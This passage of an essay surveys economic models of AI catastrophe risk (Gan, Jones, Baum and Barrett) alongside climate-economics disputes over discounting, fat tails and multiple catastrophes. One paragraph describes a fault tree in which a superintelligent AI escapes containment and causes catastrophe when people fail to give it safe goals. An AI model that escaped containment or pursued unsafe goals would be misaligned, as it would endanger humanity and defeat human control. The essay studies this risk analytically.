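In Gan's scenario, the hazard ceiling is 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If all computing power goes to safety and research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

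Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, which leaves enough time for the 17.2 months of safety research. If safety research were only 0.57 times as productive, it would take all 30 months. At any lower productivity, no policy could meet both the deadline and the safety requirement.

The true minimum is higher than 0.57, because 0.57 leaves no computing power for development. Gan constructs a policy that works, in which the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central estimate. Whether any policy can keep both between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

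At 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the scenario's full-speed benchmark. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two and a half years and 13 percent of it over the full five years. Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and does not convert risk into money. The model can therefore estimate the value of services lost by keeping a promise, but it cannot determine whether an 8 percent risk is acceptable.

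The main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year a rival would need to catch up, are judgments rather than measurements. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The central estimate of productivity is less direct, because the group judged that capping risk under outside assessment would cut the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, and Gan treats that as the effect of a 12-month pause.

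Other forecasters put the risk much lower, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan finds that using a lower figure doesn't change the productivity thresholds, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If a regulator kept the ceiling fixed, a lower risk would make its task easier.

The policy also depends on lessons from early models carrying over to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, the policy requires research to be more productive than the central estimate. The hazard ceiling alone guarantees little, since 30 months at exactly that level would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

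### Ranking many risks at once

DICE-AI and the models of Jones and Gan each deal with one source of danger. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose covering them all, from asteroids and pandemics to nuclear war and AI. They founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Their "integrated assessment" shares a name with DICE but little of its machinery. It has no growing economy and no best path of saving. It asks how large each risk is, which actions would reduce it and by how much, and then compares actions by

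(probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) / cost

The task is to choose the set of actions that most reduces the total probability within a given budget. Operations researchers call this a knapsack problem.

Looking at all risks together matters because they interact. Food stocks would help after either a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone or help prevent other catastrophes, so whether to launch it depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it.

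For AI, Baum and Barrett describe a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must all hold for a disaster to happen. One branch covers whether a superintelligent system is created and escapes containment. The other covers whether it then causes a catastrophe, which requires that people fail to give it safe goals, it does not adopt them itself, and nothing deters it. The tree can include probabilities, but Baum and Barrett warn that these will often be uncertain. Their paper presents a concept and some initial components, but does not estimate the total risk or recommend a set of actions.

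Related work goes no further than a small worked example. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion food stockpile that could feed humanity for a year. If only asteroids and comets are considered, the tracking programme reduces about 20 times as much risk per dollar as the stockpile. When nuclear war is included, the stockpile reduces about 2.5 times as much risk per dollar as the tracking programme. Barrett stresses that the inputs are only illustrative, but the reversal is a good argument for assessing risks together.

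Barrett avoids pricing lives because a value of statistical life may not suit harm on this scale. Published values for preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity, and any of them would outweigh everything else in the calculation. Comparing actions by risk reduction per dollar avoids this problem, as long as every catastrophe counts as equally bad. However, this method can only rank actions. It cannot determine how large the budget should be, which Jones's method can.

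### A social cost of compute

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a carbon price can be based on a single figure for the damage per tonne. With a similar figure for computing power, or compute, governments could decide how heavily to tax it. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research but does not propose a rate.

Jones's earlier model gives something close to a price for a year of AI, but not for a unit of compute. At a 1 percent yearly risk, the harm from running AI for one more year is equivalent to permanently losing 6 percent of consumption, against a gain of 10 percent. A price per chip would also require knowing how much each chip adds to the risk, which varies. In Gan's model, a chip raises the hazard when it is used to train a stronger model and lowers it when it is used for safety research. Better algorithms also change what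 a chip can do from one year to the next. The social cost of carbon varies with circumstances too, but an extra tonne does not become beneficial because of who emits it or why.

One reply is that governments can limit compute without pricing it, just as the 2 °C target sets a limit that does not depend on a social cost of carbon. Compute is at least measurable. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders can detect and monitor it, and can distinguish training from serving customers.

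A limit on compute fixes the pace of development but leaves the risk uncertain. One of the rules Gan studies reserves minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, which delays the final model by a year. If safety research turns out to be useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with dangerous models. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, but nobody has a comparable estimate of how much danger a given quantity of compute creates. Safety research is also hard to tell apart from research that makes models stronger.

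## The disputes over discounting and extreme outcomes

A planner weighing harm against growth must decide how much future losses count and how to treat outcomes so bad that they could dominate the calculation. Climate economists have argued about both for decades. Modellers of AI face the same arguments, though some lead to different conclusions when the harm is extinction.

### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate on goods follows from the objective that DICE's planner maximises. Under that formula, giving one person an extra dollar in year t adds this much to welfare:

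c^(−η) × 1/(1+ρ)^t

The first factor shrinks as people get richer and the second shrinks as time passes. If consumption per person grows at a rate g, the first falls by about η × g a year and the second by about ρ. The value of a future dollar therefore falls at the rate

r = ρ + η × g

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Under this rule, a future dollar counts for less because it comes later and because the person who gets it will probably be richer. With the DICE-2023 values of 1 percent for ρ and 1.5 for η, growth of 2 percent gives a discount rate of 4 percent. If people are getting poorer, g is negative and the discount rate can fall below zero.

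### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern delivered the *Stern Review* to the British government, calling for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Within weeks, Nordhaus replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this conclusion depended on the discount rate. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's very low rate but unsure what the right one was.

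| | ρ | η | Growth | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
| Nordhaus, 2006 | 3%, slowly declining | 1 | about 2% | about 5% | $7,600 |
| DICE-2007 | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | about 5.5% | $4,700 |
| Weitzman's guess at the consensus | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | $2,900 |

Between 1.4 and 5.5 percent, the same damage shrinks by a factor of 53.

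Stern's case for a low ρ is ethical. A ρ of 1.5 percent means that a person's welfare counts about half as much if they live 50 years later, only because of the date. Ramsey called this "ethically indefensible". The only ground Stern accepted for giving later people less weight is that they may never exist, so his 0.1 percent is the yearly chance that something unrelated to climate policy, such as a meteorite, wipes out humanity. That implies a 10 percent chance of extinction within a century, which the *Stern Review* admits seems high. A ρ of 1.5 percent, interpreted the same way, would imply a 78 percent chance.

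The case for matching the discount rate to market returns is that money spent on preventing climate damage could be invested instead. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, imagine climate damage of $100 trillion in a century that $10 trillion would prevent today. If other investments return 3 percent a year, the $10 trillion would grow to more than $190 trillion, and our descendants would be better off with the money. At 2 percent it would grow to only about $70 trillion, and they would be better off if we prevented the damage.

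Kemp and Van Doren also explain the weaknesses of this argument. Nobody can buy a safe asset that pays out over centuries, and interest rates reflect how people spread consumption over their own lives, not what they think they owe to others. Market data also don't produce a single discount rate, since Nordhaus's recent 4.5 percent and the Biden administration's 2 percent both start from yields on US Treasury bonds.

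Nordhaus also argued that a near-zero ρ would justify spending large sums now to prevent small losses in the distant future. Suppose scientists discover a climate problem that will cost 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onwards. With Stern's parameters, it would be worth paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to prevent it. This looks absurd, but η is partly responsible. With η at 1, losing a given share of output counts the same however rich the losers are, so only ρ discounts the loss.

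Nordhaus showed how much η matters by running DICE three ways. With his own parameters, the best carbon price in 2005 was $17 per ton of carbon. With ρ at 0.1 percent, it was $159. He then kept ρ at 0.1 percent but raised η to 2.25 so that the model matched market returns again. The price fell back to about $20. A modeller can therefore treat all generations equally and still get Nordhaus's policy. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta took a similar position on ethical grounds. He accepted a ρ near zero but wanted an η of 2 to 4, because he thought Stern gave too little weight to the poor, who in a growing economy are the people alive now.

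*Debating Climate Economics* (Ackerman 2007), a defence of Stern written for the campaign group Friends of the Earth, gives reasons to think that Stern's policy would be justified even with higher values of ρ and η than he chose. In Stern's base case, climate change costs the equivalent of 10.9 percent of consumption. Raising ρ to 1.5 percent cuts this to 3.3 percent, and raising η to 2 cuts it to 3.4 percent, but both figures are still well above the cost of stabilising emissions, which is about 1 percent of GDP. Kenneth Arrow calculated that with η at 2 and a highly sensitive climate, the benefits of Stern's policy exceed its costs at any ρ below 8.5 percent. Weitzman, using an overall discount rate of 6 percent, thought the costs clearly exceeded the benefits.

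Experts have since moved towards a middle figure. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed philosophers who work on discounting. According to *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action, but stress ethical considerations* (2023), 91 percent of the philosophers were comfortable with a rate of 2 percent, as were 77 percent of economists in an earlier survey. But only 29 of the 46 philosophers replied, and almost half of those skipped the question about the rate, so the 91 percent figure probably covers fewer than 20 people. Many of the philosophers also disliked reducing the problem to a few economic parameters.

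Part of the dispute was about DICE's faulty climate module. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2021) compared DICE-2016 with large climate models and found that its module left too much carbon dioxide in the air and warmed too slowly. Both errors push damage into the distant future, where the discount rate has the most effect. Recalibrating the module to the average of the large models left the social cost of carbon about the same, because the two errors had partly cancelled out, but made it much less sensitive to the discount rate. DICE-2023 has a new climate module, but the discount rate still matters. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), which uses a different method, also finds that a higher rate generally leads to weaker climate policy.

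### Discounting when AI speeds up growth

Under the Ramsey rule, faster growth from AI has the odd effect of making future losses count for less today. If growth in consumption per person rises to 20 percent a year, the rate Nordhaus uses as his threshold for a singularity, people will be 38 times richer after 20 years. With η still at 1.5, an extra dollar will then be worth 1/237 as much to them as it is now. Once ρ, still at 1 percent, is included, a loss of $1 million at that point is equivalent to a loss of about $3,500 today, compared with about $450,000 if growth were 2 percent.

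A loss that grows with the economy is discounted less than a fixed loss. Losing 1 percent of consumption in year 20 would count 13 percent as much as losing 1 percent today, compared with 67 percent under ordinary growth. A planner who expected such fast growth would still do little about damage to goods a few decades away.

The expectation that future people will be richer is not a reason to discount the losses from extinction, because extinction would leave no future people. The *Stern Review* makes the general point that discount rates apply only to small changes along a given path. When two paths are very different, the planner has to compare total welfare on each. In that comparison, growth makes each future year of life more valuable, and only the pure rate of time preference, ρ, reduces its weight.

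For a near-term risk to people now alive, even ρ matters little. A catastrophe ten years away keeps 99 percent of its weight at Stern's ρ and 74 percent at Nordhaus's 3 percent, so the two weights differ by a factor of 1.3. Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which already reflects whatever discounting people apply to their own futures, so a high ρ does not call for a further cut to the value of the years each victim would lose.

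The old dispute returns once the planner counts people not yet born. If population and living standards stayed constant forever, total discounted future welfare would equal about 1,000 years of current welfare at a ρ of 0.1 percent and about 33 years at 3 percent. Nordhaus warned that a near-zero ρ puts present decisions on a "hair trigger", so that countries might start wars today over speculative technologies three centuries ahead. An AI model that counted every future generation would have the same problem, since a small change in a guessed probability could swing the result.

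Stern sets ρ at 0.1 percent to account for dangers that the planner cannot affect. But the danger from AI depends on what the planner does, so it has to enter the model as a separate hazard rate that policy can change.

### An objection to using the framework at all

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might be harmful. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Firms that bear only part of the harm don't adopt it gradually on their own.

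The Forbes article *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* attacks this work. It argues that the model depends on the Ramsey growth framework and that this framework is scientifically shaky. It also warns that AI economics could become a tool for a preset policy agenda, as it says climate economics has. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, promoted the article.

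The objection is right that science does not determine ρ and η. But anyone who compares a cost now with a benefit later gives the future some weight, and the framework makes that weight explicit so that others can change it. The finding about firms also holds at any discount rate, because a firm that ignores part of the harm has a reason to adopt sooner than a planner who counts all of it. How much sooner depends on the parameters, and so does any specific tax or delay that a regulator might derive from the model.

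### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's deeper worry was about extreme outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that the expected loss from climate change is infinite under certain conditions, a result he called the dismal theorem.

1. Nobody knows how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, and the data are too limited to show even how widely the possibilities are spread.
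2. With a known spread, a bell curve might describe the possibilities, and its extremes become negligible very quickly. Having to estimate the spread from limited data produces a fat tail, in which extremes become unlikely only slowly.
3. Extreme warming pushes consumption towards zero. In the standard utility formula, the value of an extra dollar then rises without limit.
4. Far enough into the tail, that value rises faster than the probability falls. The average over all outcomes is therefore infinite, and the planner would give up almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst cases.

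Suppose, for example, that consumption today is 1 and η is 2, so that the utility of consumption c is −1/c. Suppose also that each tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the one before.

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Welfare loss | Expected loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 99 | 0.19 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 999 | 0.29 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.001% | 9,999 | 0.39 |

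Each row adds about 0.1, so the total keeps growing as the modeller adds rows, and the answer depends on where they stop. If each row were instead a hundred times less likely than the one above, the total would settle at about 0.10.

Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people's aversion to very low consumption strong enough, for the expected loss to grow without limit. Society also has to be unable to learn that things are going badly and act in time. He pointed out that infinite aversion to zero consumption would justify unlimited spending against any tiny chance of ruin, yet nobody treats the risk from asteroids that way. This is a good reply to the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but it is less effective against the weaker claim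 that unlikely outcomes could account for most of the expected loss, which requires only a moderately fat tail.

In AI models like Jones's, a finite value of life keeps the expected loss finite. With η at 2, utility in Jones's model is 6 today and 0 after extinction. If nothing is worse than extinction, the loss in any row of the table is at most 6, and the expected loss rises no further than 0.067 however many rows are added.

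The drawback of this solution is that the result depends on the size of the bound. Weitzman had noticed the same problem with capping climate losses. For AI, the bound is the value of life, which Barrett warned may not suit harm on this scale. It also rises steeply if the planner counts future generations.

When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so a small chance of enormous growth can dominate the average, just as a small chance of ruin does in Weitzman's theorem. Jones's planner is close to this case with η at 1.01, and accepts a 93 percent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption.

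### Arbitrary inputs and missing collapses

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck, in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), called integrated assessment models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". He argued that modellers choose inputs such as the discount rate more or less arbitrarily, that damage functions have almost no basis in theory or data, and that the models provide no information about catastrophes. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) accuses climate economists of specifying damage with "incredible certitude". It describes an alternative in which the planner accepts a range of discount rates and climate models, and picks the policy whose worst shortfall from the best available choice, across that range, is smallest.

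Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, go further and argue that DICE cannot produce an economic collapse, whatever the level of damage. This is because damage cannot slow DICE's preset productivity growth. If income per head grows by 1.8 percent a year for 80 years, it quadruples, so people would still be twice as rich as they are today if warming then destroyed half of all output.

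They also accuse Nordhaus of misreporting the science, and on this point they have the better argument. He cited a 2008 survey of tipping points, with Lenton as lead author, as finding no critical ones within 300 years until warming reached 3 °C. Lenton and his co-authors had warned in the survey that Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet could tip at 2 °C or less, and that several other systems might tip this century. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt, not how long before the melting became irreversible.

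Researchers at the University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker (2026), a think tank that studies climate risk for investors, reported the judgements of more than 60 climate scientists. The scientists expected damage above 2 °C to spread from one sector to another and to undermine growth itself, whereas many models assume that growth continues at a slightly lower rate. They also stressed that societies suffer from local extremes, which barely show up in the global average temperature that models like DICE use. Climate scientists are better placed to judge these extremes than to judge how economies would respond.

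The modellers had already conceded some of this. Barrage and Nordhaus allowed for tipping points and made other changes in DICE-2023, which brought its damage coefficient to almost twice that of the 2016 version. Others defend the framework but not its usual settings. In *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, Simon Dietz and Stern (2015) let warming harm the sources of growth and made damage rise more steeply. They found that, with these changes, Nordhaus's own approach supports deep cuts in emissions. Folini and colleagues similarly concluded that the equations in DICE's climate module were fit for purpose and only the numbers were wrong.

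Pindyck's criticism applies even more strongly to AI. Folini and colleagues could test DICE against large physical models, but no such benchmark exists for the danger from a given AI system, so Jones and Gan had to rely on guesses and judgments. Pindyck has suggested asking experts directly about the chance of very bad climate outcomes. AI modellers already do something similar, and the answers vary widely.

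DICE's omission of collapse carries over to only some AI models. DICE-AI inherits it along with the damage function. But in Jones's models, humanity either dies out or carries on unharmed, so they leave out lesser disasters, such as one that kills many people or halts growth for a century.

### Several catastrophes at once

Ian Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) identifies a problem that affects even a model with perfect inputs. Economists usually assess one catastrophe at a time and recommend preventing it if the benefit exceeds the cost. This can give the wrong answer when the catastrophes are large, because the benefits of preventing several of them add together while the costs multiply.

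Suppose society faces five independent catastrophes and η is 2. People would permanently give up 20 percent of their consumption to remove any one of them, and removing it costs 15 percent. Each project passes the test when considered alone. In Martin and Pindyck's formula, the value of preventing n of them, relative to preventing none, is

(1 + 0.25n) × 0.85^n

The 0.25 is the 20 percent benefit converted into welfare terms (1/0.8 − 1). The value is 1.06 for preventing one catastrophe, peaks at 1.08 for two and falls to just under 1 for all five, which is slightly worse than preventing none. Society should prevent two and accept the other three, because each sacrifice makes people poorer and so increases the welfare loss from the next.

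When the costs and benefits are small, this effect nearly disappears and the usual method works. Jones's rougher figure of 1.8 percent of GDP for AI safety is probably small enough to assess separately. His baseline figure of 15.8 percent is too large, because a society that spent that much on AI safety would have less left to spend on preventing pandemics or nuclear war. The dangers also interact in the other direction, because preventing extinction by AI is worth more if something else is unlikely to kill everyone soon afterwards.
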